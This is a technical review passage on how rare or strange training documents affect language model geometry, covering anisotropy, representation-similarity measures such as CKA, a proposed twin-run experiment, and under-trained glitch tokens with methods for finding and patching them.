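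$$\frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

If the shared and individual parts of each activation have the same length, two unrelated activations have a cosine of 0.5, compared with about 0.016 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The formula at the end of the previous section implies that a plain gradient step on one document would change a layer's output on an unrelated document half as much as on the document itself. Side effects could therefore spread much further than we would expect from the overlap between individual features.

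Earlier work attributed anisotropy to the updates that rare tokens receive, to shared input and output embeddings, or to the attention mechanism itself. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) give frequent tokens a larger role. They tracked token embeddings across checkpoints and measured how far each one strayed from its own average position. In two families of next-token predictors, Pythia and SmolLM2, frequent tokens stayed closer to their averages, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and the logarithm of frequency. In two EuroBERT models, which are trained to fill in masked words on data balanced across languages, the correlations were only about −0.2 and 0.1.

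A curved surface looks almost flat close up, and a point that moves a small distance $t$ along it leaves the tangent plane by only about $t^2$. If a frequent token moves by 0.1, it leaves the plane by about 0.01. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation that the weight multiplies, so directions within the plane receive much larger updates. Later layers then rely more on those directions, which further increases their share of the next gradients. Layers process all tokens with the same weights, so training may pull rare tokens towards the same directions.

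Bernas and colleagues tested this in ten models. Early in training, the main directions of the activations around chosen tokens often had more than ten times as much squared gradient per dimension as an equal number of other directions. The effect was usually weaker late in training. Part of the effect is arithmetic, because directions with large activations tend to produce large gradients whatever made the activations large. The models also differ in many ways besides token frequency, so the link from frequency to anisotropy still depends mainly on the theory.

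They suggest that anisotropy forms early and lasts because later updates are smaller. That wouldn't count as persistence in the sense used here, since the uneven frequencies that supposedly cause anisotropy continue throughout training.

### How word statistics produce a circle

Finer shapes, such as the circle of months, depend on which words appear together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived several of these shapes for word embedding models, which learn one vector per word purely from how often words occur near each other. The relevant quantity for words $i$ and $j$ is approximately

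$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the two words occur together and $P_iP_j$ is the probability expected by chance. With enough dimensions, the product of two words' vectors approximately equals $M_{ij}$. Karkada and colleagues found that for months, $M_{ij}$ depends almost entirely on the time between them. March is to May roughly what October is to December.

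Four seasons are enough to show why this rule produces a circle. Suppose $M$ is 1 for a season with itself, 0.1 for neighbouring seasons and −0.6 for opposite ones, which means that "winter" and "summer" occur together about 55% as often as chance. These vectors reproduce all three numbers, apart from rounding:

| Season | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
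| Winter | 0.89 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.89 | −0.22 | 0.39 |
| Summer | −0.89 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Autumn | 0 | −0.89 | −0.22 | 0.39 |

The first two coordinates put the seasons a quarter-turn apart on a circle. The next adds a small up-and-down ripple, and the last disappears when we subtract the average. With more words in the cycle, the same calculation gives pairs of sine and cosine waves. The slowest waves are the largest, so a plot of the two main axes shows a circle, and further axes add ripples. Years don't wrap around, and the theory correctly predicts an open, rippled curve for them. The predicted shapes closely matched those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal representations of a large language model, although the proofs cover only the embedding models.

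The circular arrangement of the months is surprisingly robust. Karkada and colleagues took a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words and removed every entry that paired two months, only 144 in all. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in the right order around a circle, leaving aside "May", which has other meanings. Many other words carry the same seasonal information, since "ski", for example, occurs more often with "December" than with "August". The seasonal pattern gets stronger as the number of these words grows.

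A few strange documents about December would therefore be unlikely to disturb the circle, because many other words help determine its shape. But the position of an invented name that occurs only in those documents could depend almost entirely on them.

### How often a fact has to appear

Facts seem to need a lot of repetition before they take a simple geometric form. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as the one between musicians and their instruments. For each relation, they looked for a single formula, $o \approx Ws + b$, that turns the middle-layer vector $s$ for a subject ("Miles Davis") into the final vector $o$ that yields the answer ("trumpet"). They estimated each formula from eight examples and used it to edit the subject's vector, for instance to try to make the model answer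 "guitar". They then recorded how often the edits worked.

Edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, once a relation's subjects and answers had occurred together often enough. The threshold was about 1,000 co-occurrences per pair in OLMo 7B, 2,000 in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 in OLMo 1B. In the OLMo models, it didn't matter whether training reached the threshold early or late. Success correlated more strongly with how often the pairs occurred together (0.82) than with how often the subjects (0.66) or the answers (0.59) occurred overall.

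Relations below the threshold sometimes had a linear representation too, and a model could know a fact without representing it linearly. A star and its constellation occurred together in the training data only about 21 times on average. OLMo 7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when its prompt included five examples, but only 44% of the edits worked. A token's frequency also does not necessarily change how a model processes it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable evidence that Pythia models use different computations to copy rare and common tokens.

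Merullo and colleagues didn't alter the frequencies, so common relations might be more linear for some other reason. Still, an odd fact stated once in a single document is far below all three thresholds. If a model learns the fact at all, it may well store it outside the linear structure.

The geometry also roughly reflects how often terms appeared in the training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model on OLMo 7B to estimate a term's frequency from how well the linear formulas worked. When they applied it to GPT-J, its estimates of how often answers appeared were within a factor of ten of the actual count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for estimates based on output probabilities. Individual estimates could be badly wrong. "Princess Diana" occurs about 27,000 times in GPT-J's training text, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it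 was Prince Harry.

### Memorizing without a map

A model can also memorize relations without arranging them in any recognisable way. Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, trained small transformers on artificial networks of 60 points. Given one point, the model had to name a point it leads to. All the models learned this almost perfectly. Reddy and colleagues then checked whether points more steps apart in the network also had vectors that were further apart.

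| Network | Rank correlation between steps and vector distance |
|---|---|
| Ring | 0.04 |
| Chain | 0.04 |
| Every point leads to three others | 0.33 |
| Mostly local links, with some random long ones | 0.63 |

All the points on a ring have the same role, so a model can give them arbitrary codes and look up each successor. Points in an irregular network have different roles, which seems to leave fewer codes that work. The months form a circle and this ring did not, perhaps because text links every month to all the others with varying strength, while the ring task supplied only the next point.

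*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) describes models that memorized the links of a large network with many long arms branching from a centre. The models were also trained to find paths along some of the arms. They could then produce complete paths along other arms, where they had been trained only on the separate links. A lookup table would have to chain many steps to do this, but the models' vectors reflected distances between points that had never occurred together. Similar geometry appeared when models memorized smaller networks without any training in finding paths, even though a lookup table would have been just as compact.

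The two papers used different networks and different tests of geometry, so it isn't clear how much they disagree. Both used artificial tasks, and Reddy and colleagues' largest model had fewer than 2 million parameters. A run of random characters in a corrupted file is probably more like the chain than ordinary language. A model might learn to reproduce it without forming any meaningful arrangement around it.

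### What separately trained models share

If the statistics of text determine the geometry, models trained separately on similar text should end up with similar arrangements. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine small Pythia models that differed in their random seed. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another's raw activations worse than guessing the average would. After a single rotation of the activations, it worked almost as well as on its own model. The rotations looked random, which suggests that the axes vary arbitrarily with the seed while the arrangement of the points stays much the same.

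A Stanford group tested the same idea on larger models from different developers. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato’s Key*, took 12 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, and formed 20 pairs. In each pair they read the donor model's vector $z_A$ at a subject such as "France" and converted it for the recipient model with

$$\hat z_B = \mu_B + s\,R\,(z_A-\mu_A)$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two models' average vectors, $R$ is a rotation (which may include a reflection) and $s$ is a single scale factor. They gave the recipient the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and replaced its vector at "Germany" with the converted vector for "France". If the recipient answered "Paris", the transfer had worked.

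The median success rate was 41% on subjects not used to fit the rotation. Swapping in the recipient model's own vector for "France" worked 55% of the time, so much of the failure came from the swap rather than the conversion. Random and shuffled rotations succeeded at most 2.2% of the time. Rotation and uniform scaling preserve angles and ratios of distances, so the success must come from relative positions that the two models already share. More flexible conversions, which could have corrected for differences in shape, rarely did better.

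Shared training data is the most likely explanation, because it fits the co-occurrence theory and the developers all draw heavily on public web text. Similar architectures may also contribute. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found similar patterns in the weights of eleven GPT-2-style models trained on different languages and kinds of text.

Unusual data can alter the overall shape if there is enough of it. *Logic Before Language* trained one model on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic followed by about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, and another on the text alone. At the end, the first model still had a lower effective rank, although the two predicted text almost equally well. But the logic data was 2.5 million times the size of the strange 1,000-token document in the first section.

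Agreement about the overall shape reveals little about whether a document of that size had an effect. *Plato's Key* used only facts that both models could recall, which probably left out most of the rare names whose positions a strange document could affect. Moving one subject among 5,000 would change the success rate by at most 0.02 percentage points. The directions that account for most of the spread in a model's vectors also aren't always the ones its answers depend on. When Li and colleagues removed the ten largest from OLMo 2 7B's final vectors, accuracy on science questions fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%, whereas keeping only those ten reduced it to 15.5%. An anomaly could therefore change a model's answers about one obscure subject while barely changing the effective rank or the best rotation.

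## How to tell whether the arrangement has changed

To find a change that small, researchers have to compare two models input by input. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's can mislead badly, because rotating the latent space changes the activation values but preserves the distances between points. McCann's small Pythia models matched only after such a rotation. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, found much the same in small GPT-2 models. The cosine between the raw activations of two differently seeded runs was typically within 0.005 of zero, as if the models had nothing in common, but a measure that ignores rotation scored the similarity of their layers at 0.88 to 0.99 out of 1.

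### Comparing tables of similarities

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing neural networks. They argue that a measure should ignore rotations and uniform scaling but not every invertible linear transformation. A measure that ignored all invertible linear transformations would give the same score to almost any two representations with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. With such a measure, testing a model that has 4,096 numbers per token on 4,000 sentences would not show whether the arrangement had changed.

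Let $X$ hold one model's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each number, after subtracting every column's average. Let $Y$ hold the other model's activations for the same inputs. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{T}X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{T}X\rVert\,\lVert Y^{T}Y\rVert}$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The same score comes from making a table for each model, with the dot product of every pair of inputs, and taking the cosine between the two tables. A rotation leaves both tables alone.

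Take four seasons on a circle, with winter at (1, 0), summer at (−1, 0), spring at (0, 1) and autumn at (0, −1). Rotating them all by 90 degrees gives a CKA of exactly 1. Now leave winter and summer in place and move spring to (0, 3) and autumn to (0, −3). $Y^TX$ then has 2 and 6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, $X^TX$ has 2 and 2, and $Y^TY$ has 2 and 18, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{2^2+6^2}{\sqrt{2^2+2^2}\,\sqrt{2^2+18^2}}=\frac{40}{2.828\times 18.11}\approx 0.78$$

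The score has dropped by a fifth, yet the straight lines that separated each season from the other three still separate them.

In representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, researchers also make a table for each model and then correlate the tables. They can fill the tables with distances or similarities and can choose the type of correlation. These choices can change the score considerably. For the stretched seasons, an ordinary correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.32, and a rank correlation is 0. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, point out that a version with squared distances and suitable centering carries the same information as CKA. Two studies could therefore report scores of 0.78 and 0.32 for the same change.

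A researcher can also build one of the tables from a hypothesis. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) compares a model's table with one based on the inputs' meanings and another based only on their output labels. For a planted document about an invented person, a researcher could make a table in which all prompts naming that person are alike, then check whether the treated model's table matches it better than its twin's does.

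### Average differences, holes and probes

Twin runs that separate late in training share most of their coordinate system, so it is reasonable again to subtract one run's representations from the other's. Averaging the differences over many inputs shows whether the anomaly pushed all the representations in a common direction, and researchers have used such averages to identify the subject of narrow fine-tuning. But opposite movements cancel in the average. Spring moved by (0, 2) and autumn by (0, −2), so the average difference for the stretched seasons is zero.

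Persistent homology counts clusters and holes. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* applies a version of it to activations that draws a line between any two points no further apart than some distance $\varepsilon$, fills in every triangle whose three sides are present, and lets $\varepsilon$ grow. The original seasons join into a ring at 1.41, and the hole in the ring closes at 2, when the lines across it appear. The record of these distances is called the barcode. After the stretch, winter and summer join at 2, before spring and autumn reach them at 3.16, so the hole never forms. But a barcode doesn't record which input sits where, so it would stay the same if winter and spring swapped places, even though the seasons would then be out of order.

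| Change to the seasons | CKA | Correlation of distances | Average difference | Hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate all by 90° | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) | Same |
| Shift all by (3, 0) | 1 | 1 | (3, 0) | Same |
| Move spring and autumn to (0, ±3) | 0.78 | 0.32 | (0, 0) | Gone |
| Swap winter and spring | 0.5 | −0.5 | (0, 0) | Same |

A newly trained probe would identify every season perfectly in all four cases. A linear probe predicts a property from activations $h$ as $\hat y = g(Wh+b)$, where training on labelled examples sets $W$ and $b$. A new probe can therefore adapt to changes in the geometry, which makes it useful for checking whether information is still present but poor at detecting deformation.

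Probe results need careful interpretation. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the concern that a probe may memorize its training examples instead of finding information in the model. Control tasks address this by giving the probe labels it could learn only by memorizing. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a model was trained on benchmark questions, calls for another control. If the suspect and comparison questions are worded differently, a probe could tell them apart without any trace of training, so its accuracy has to beat that of the best classifier that uses only the surface text. Failure to find a trace is also weak evidence that none exists, since the information may be encoded nonlinearly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that later layers may never use information that a probe can read.

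### Where CKA goes wrong

CKA is the most common of these measures, and its failures run in both directions. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved how far the score falls when some of the points move a long way together. If a share $\rho$ of the points stays put and the rest move further and further in one direction, CKA approaches

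$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \text{mean of the unmoved points}\rVert^2}{\text{average squared length of all points}}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

where $D$ is a measure of effective dimension. Because CKA subtracts the average, moving everything except one point is equivalent to moving that point alone. With 10,000 inputs, an outlier of average length and $D=100$, the limit is about 0.001. The other 9,999 points could be in exactly the same arrangement.

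A shift of this kind can be harmless. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement, its output stays the same. Davari and colleagues showed something similar on a small image classifier. When they moved the representations of one class of images in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes, CKA fell almost to zero, but a single linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of one image also lowered CKA greatly, but only when they moved it very far.

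Davari and colleagues then retrained the network to produce the CKA scores they wanted between its layers, making the grid of scores look like a Christmas tree, a carrot and a goblin. Accuracy was between 85.3% and 85.7%, compared with 85.9% originally. Ordinary training wouldn't aim for this, and they say they don't mean to discredit work that uses CKA. They recommend using several measures together, including the Procrustes distance, which finds the rotation that best lines up two sets of points and measures the gap that remains.

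CKA can also miss a real change, which is probably the bigger problem for rare examples. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that if one axis of variation changes completely, CKA falls by roughly that axis's squared variance divided by the sum of all the axes' squared variances. Suppose one axis holds 97% of the variance and three others hold 1% each. Scrambling one of the small axes would leave CKA at about 0.9999. Yet small axes can matter a great deal, as they did when OLMo 2 answered science questions.

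Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed that a good measure of similarity should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network does and insensitive to changes that don't. Every measure they tested had weaknesses by this standard, and in some settings all of them appeared to fail.

Small samples bias CKA upwards. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the score drifts towards 1, even for unrelated random data, as the number of dimensions outgrows the number of inputs. For purely random activations, the expected score is about $p/(p+n)$, with $p$ dimensions and $n$ inputs, so 200 prompts and 4,096 dimensions would give 0.95. A corrected version removes much of this bias, but Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator of CKA can be entirely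 unbiased. They show that the squared distance between the two models' tables does have an unbiased estimator. However, they warn that the usual error bars on this distance, which come from recomputing it on random resamples of the data, become unreliable when two models are nearly identical, as twins might be. They suggest a permutation test instead.

### What to compare the difference with

A CKA of 0.97 between twins is hard to interpret without knowing what other pairs of runs would score. One comparison is with runs that differ in their seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released ten such runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Linguistic probes gave similar results across seeds, but agreement between the runs' answers to multiple-choice questions was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Two of the ten runs at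 the largest size were outliers, so a baseline of two or three seeds could be unrepresentative.

For each training objective, *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compares all 45 pairs of ten runs. Each run appears in nine pairs, so treating the 45 comparisons as independent would make the baseline look more precise than it is.

The seed baseline shows whether a difference is large, but not whether the anomaly's content caused it. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained networks to a chosen step, copied them, disturbed one copy slightly and continued training both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies diverge, but this sensitivity fell quickly as training went on. Two runs that differ in one early document will therefore diverge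 even if that document is an ordinary recipe. To control for this, we need a third run with an ordinary document in the anomaly's position.

### An experiment that would answer the question

Start with a run and copy it just before the anomaly. One copy trains on the strange document, another on an ordinary document of the same length, and the control on whatever the data originally contained. All three then continue on the same data, with software that makes repeated runs come out identical, and save checkpoints at short intervals at first and longer ones later. For a set of inputs $S$ and a distance $d_t$ between two runs' representations at step $t$, the effect of the anomaly's content is

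$$E_t(S)=d_t(\text{anomaly},\text{control};S)-d_t(\text{placebo},\text{control};S)$$

The whole procedure needs repeating with several seeds, which also supplies the seed baseline.

$S$ should include the strange document, prompts about its subject, similar documents that were in none of the runs, and unrelated text. The similar documents are essential. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* inserted thousands of documents into a stage of OLMo 2 1B's training. Scientific papers that were in neither run became more probable in the treated model by 0.042 nats per token (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Papers that were in the training data gained only 0.023 more. Without the unseen papers for comparison, the whole gain would have looked like memory of a paper, when most of it came from training on other papers.

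A curve of $E_t$ over time would show whether the difference persists or decays, but not whether it affects the model's answers. To test that, a researcher could take a prompt on which the treated and placebo models answer differently, copy the placebo model's activation into the treated model at one layer, and let the later layers run. If the answers then agree, the difference at that layer was responsible. If the treated model's answer doesn't change, the deformation may be real but have no effect on the answer. Swaps on unrelated prompts would show how much the copying itself disrupts the model, since even closely matched models don't have perfectly matching coordinates.

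The swap would be worth repeating at several checkpoints. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used prompts about events with a starting year and replaced the model's activation at the year with one from a prompt naming a different year. In a model with 1 billion parameters, this raised the task score by 0.32 at step 1,000 but lowered it by 0.73 at the end of training, so the information that was replaced had gone from hurting the answer to helping it.

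Such an experiment takes a lot of compute, but two papers suggest ways to reduce it. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes how to restart pretraining from a public checkpoint with edited data, without repeating the earlier part of the run. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) proposes putting many independent experiments into a single run. That works well for testing whether a model learned a particular fact, but it is less suitable here because any change on unrelated text could come from any of the other insertions.

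### How close existing studies come

No study published by early December 2026 appears to do all of this for rare examples in language model pretraining. Two come fairly close, but each leaves out different parts.

Speck and Shepard trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, four for each of eight seeds. The four models for each seed were bit-for-bit identical for the first 199 steps. At step 200 of 9,536, three of them each received a different 194-token passage in one of the batch's 256 rows: a paragraph about a real stand-in drummer for the Beatles, a paragraph about an invented pianist, or random keyboard characters. The fourth trained on the original row. Because the text surrounding the three passages was the same, each passage could serve as a placebo for the others.

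Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of the two paragraphs predicted it better than models that had seen the other, by about 0.04 nats, for every seed. At the end of training, this advantage was no longer detectable. The evidence for complete forgetting is stronger for the invented pianist than for the drummer, because the final test could reliably detect effects as small as 0.025 nats for the pianist but 0.079 nats for the drummer. The drummer's original advantage of 0.044 nats could have survived in full undetected.

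The final models' layers had CKA scores of 0.937 to 0.997 with their twins, and the scores didn't depend detectably on which passage the model had seen. Distances between weights need a placebo for comparison, because an insertion can make runs drift apart regardless of what it says. Fifty steps after the insertion, the distance between treated models and their twins was 0.4% of the distance between models trained from different seeds. By the end of training it had grown to 44%, while the memory of the passage faded, and random characters produced almost the same distance as prose. Speck and Shepard report CKA only after the passage's effect had decayed, and they didn't swap activations to test for a causal role.

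*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* has a much better decay curve, on a larger model. The researchers matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip. They scored the documents at 24 checkpoints and had an official run with another seed for comparison. For documents inserted once, the average effect fell to 68% of its measured peak after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates and to 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. However, they measured only how probable the documents were, so their results don't show whether the model's geometry changed. The documents were also mostly ordinary papers, encyclopedia pages and forum posts, and the model had already trained on 4 trillion tokens.

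*Lost but not erased* (2026) compares speech models that switched languages with models never trained on the first language, but a whole language is far more exposure than a rare example.

Part of the gap might be easy to close, because Speck and Shepard kept checkpoints from 50 and 100 steps after the insertion, and the passage's effect was clearly present at 50 steps. Measuring CKA on prompts about the pianist at both checkpoints, and swapping activations between runs given different passages, would show whether a single strange document changes how the model represents its subject before the effect fades.

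## Tokens that training rarely or never touched

Speck and Shepard's models showed no detectable memory of the invented pianist by the end of training. Some oddities do last through training, and the best-known ones involve tokens that hardly appeared in the training text.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe finding these tokens by accident while clustering GPT models' token embeddings. When they looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster, the same odd strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 responded to similar requests with insults, unrelated words or "I can't hear you."

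They then tested all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and found 374 that caused trouble. Of these, 241 were mostly fragments such as "bsite", which ChatGPT turned into "website". The other 133 produced the stranger failures, and researchers now call such tokens glitch tokens.

In a follow-up, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, showed three open models a few examples of copying and recorded how often the models copied the next string correctly:

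| Model | 85 glitch tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The models copied nonsense strings well, so an unfamiliar string isn't enough to cause the problem. The tokenizer splits a nonsense string into several familiar tokens, but a glitch token is a single unfamiliar one.

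### How a vocabulary acquires unused tokens

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, and sometimes use different text for each. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent adjacent pair into a new token. A username that appears often in a few long forum threads can get its own token this way. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the GPT tokenizer was built from raw web text, including Reddit threads, shop databases and game logs, and that OpenAI then left much of this out of the training text. They called this a "possible, partial explanation", and later researchers have largely adopted it.

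Merging also leaves unused tokens behind when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same text. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the tokenizer of Qwen3.8-27B builds the token "Infrastructure" from the intermediate token "rastructure". Once the whole word has a token, "rastructure" hardly ever appears separately. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) cites an estimate that about 10% of the tokens in major tokenizers are leftovers of this kind. Some of the original glitch tokens look like leftovers too, since "GoldMagikarp" is part of " SolidGoldMagikarp".

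### What training does to an unused vector

Suppose a token is in the vocabulary but never appears in the training text. The model has an input embedding and an output vector $g(y)$ for it, both of which start as small random numbers. The input embedding can affect the loss only when the token is in the input, so its gradient is zero at every step.

The output vector does receive gradients, because the formula for next-token probabilities includes every token in the vocabulary. After the text $x$, a plain gradient step gives

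$$g_{\text{new}}(y) = g_{\text{old}}(y) - \eta\,\big(p(y\mid x)-t_y\big)\,f(x)$$

where $t_y$ is 1 if $y$ is the true next token and 0 otherwise. The update moves the true token's output vector towards the final vector $f(x)$ and moves every other token's away from it, in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. An unused token is never the true one, so all its updates point away. Final vectors share much of their direction (the anisotropy described earlier), so these small pushes add up, and they move all the unused tokens in roughly the same direction. The push weakens as it succeeds. When the token's probability has fallen from one in 50,000 to one in a billion, a plain gradient step moves its vector 20,000 times less.

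Weight decay may act on both vectors. With no other updates, the fraction of a vector that remains after $n$ steps is

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^n \approx e^{-\eta\lambda n}$$

At a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, an unused input embedding shrinks to about 74% of its starting size after 10,000 steps, 5% after 100,000 and 0.01% after 300,000. If developers exempt embeddings from decay, as both OLMo teams did, the unused embedding keeps its random starting values throughout training.

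Either outcome causes problems. Later layers were never trained on the random vector, which might by chance resemble something unrelated. A vector near zero contributes almost nothing to the residual stream, so what the first layers add soon outweighs it. If many unused tokens have nearly the same vector, the model also has little to distinguish them by. That may be why GPT-3, asked to repeat "EStreamFrame", replied with another glitch token, "SpaceEngineers".

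In models that use one table for both input and output, the output push also moves the input embedding. A comment on *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a post about OpenAI's open-weight model, points out that attributing unused tokens' short vectors to weight decay assumes the two tables are separate.

These differences may help explain why the position of glitch tokens varies between models. In GPT-J, they lay about 0.06 from the centre of all the embeddings, compared with an average of 1.00 for all tokens. In GPT-2 XL, they were among the farthest tokens from the centre, at about 3.3 compared with an average of 1.84. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the glitch tokens' embeddings had stayed close to their starting values, and that those values differed between the two models.

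### Tokens that are merely rare

Most rare tokens do get some training, but far less than common ones. In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) scaled token frequencies from a collection of Wikipedia articles up to a training run of 200 billion tokens. At that scale, the rarest tokens would occur about 1,660 times, and a token that makes up 0.83% of the text would occur about 1.66 billion times. From such frequencies, they estimated that common tokens get about a million times as much gradient signal as rare ones.

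This calculation uses token frequencies, not measured gradients, and probably overstates the gap. With their assumed batch size of 16,384 tokens, the run has about 12.2 million steps. A token receives at most one update per step, however often it occurs in the batch, so the gap in the number of updates is closer to 7,000 to one. Optimizers that rescale gradients also make a rare token's few updates larger.

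Jaiswal and colleagues measured the embeddings of a model with 1 billion parameters. Rare tokens had shorter vectors than common ones, and as training continued their vectors shrank while those of common tokens grew. Weight decay would have this effect if updates were too infrequent to offset it. At the settings used above, the vector of a token that appears once every 7,350 steps, like the rarest ones here, would lose about a fifth of its length between appearances. More training of the same kind therefore won't necessarily help a rare token catch up.

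### Finding them

In 2024, Land and Bartolo published a general method for detecting under-trained tokens. They inspect the tokenizer, rank tokens by their weights, and prompt the model to check whether it can repeat the most suspicious ones. They found under-trained tokens in a wide range of models, typically 0.1–1% of the vocabulary.

The centre of the embeddings is a poor reference point for the ranking, as GPT-2 XL shows, and tokens known to be unused are a better one. *MUTANT* (2025), a study of tokenizer design that follows Land and Bartolo, added dummy tokens that never occurred in training, averaged their embeddings, and looked for the real tokens closest to that average. It compared two models whose tokenizers were built from the same text and shared the first 90% of their vocabulary. One tokenizer filled the remaining 10% with more word pieces and the other with phrases of several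 words. The model with phrases had far fewer tokens near the dummy average. The choice of tokenizer can therefore prevent part of the problem, although the study's comparison measured the tokens' positions, not how the models behaved when given them.

Miyashita looked for neglected tokens in the output vectors alone, without running the model. The method finds the main axes of the table of output vectors and scores each token by

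$$\sum_k S_k\,|U_{yk}|$$

Here $S_k$ is the strength of axis $k$ and $U_{yk}$ is the token's share in it. Each product is one coordinate of the token's output vector, so the score essentially measures that vector's length. In GPT-OSS-120B, the lowest scores went to reserved entries that decode to nothing, followed by a group that included Chinese lottery spam and a Chinese glitch token already well known to users. In a small Qwen model, the lowest scores also went to the Thai words for "that" and "have", so a low score is only a reason to test a token. Miyashita has not yet checked the method against lists of confirmed glitch tokens.

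The same analysis can also pick out words that are over-represented in the training data. In Gemma 2 2B, the strongest axis corresponds to English words printed with the old long s, which Miyashita attributes to a large volume of scanned historical books. The weights alone can't confirm this explanation. The words' output vectors are very similar, with an average cosine of 0.88, but the shared push on rarely used tokens would also make vectors similar. Counts from the training data would show whether these words were over-represented or neglected.

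### Getting around a bad vector

Tang and colleagues found a way to avoid glitch tokens without changing any weights. When asked about "fortawesome", which it received as a single token, one model described a fort-building game. When a space split the word, the model correctly described a library of icons. *GlitchPatch* searches for another sequence of tokens that spells exactly the same string, tests up to eight candidates in full prompts, and stores the best one if it passes further checks. A program then replaces the glitch token with the stored sequence before the model receives the input.

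Across ten chat models released between 2023 and 2026, this fixed 85% of glitch tokens on average. Undoing the last merge fixed only 38–44% in the three models where Tang and colleagues tried it. Of two methods that alter the model, attaching a small trained adapter fixed 71%, and editing the embeddings, a technique from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), fixed 58%.

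These percentages count a token as a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. This broad definition covered 12–20% of each vocabulary, so the totals aren't comparable with Land and Bartolo's. Splitting a word into smaller pieces may also make spelling and counting easier whether or not its token was under-trained. But the method fixed 82% of the tokens that models had failed to repeat. It also lowered the loss on the text following a glitch token by 3.8%, which suggests that the models captured the string's meaning better.

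Since the weights stayed the same, the models must already have been able to handle most of these strings. The fault was mostly in the glitch tokens' own vectors. The result may not carry over to base models, which have had no post-training. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that a base Llama model became robust to unusual ways of splitting text only after instruction fine-tuning.

Strange replies can have causes other than glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues list Claude Opus 5 among the recent models with glitch tokens, but the report they cite, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes a prompt that refers to text "below" and ends without including any. Its author thinks Claude simply continues the unfinished prompt.

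### Whether post-training repairs them

Post-training leaves many glitch tokens unrepaired. ChatGPT had already been through post-training when it failed to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found 7,895 glitch tokens in seven models, most of which were tuned for chat. Every model in the *GlitchPatch* tests was also a chat model.

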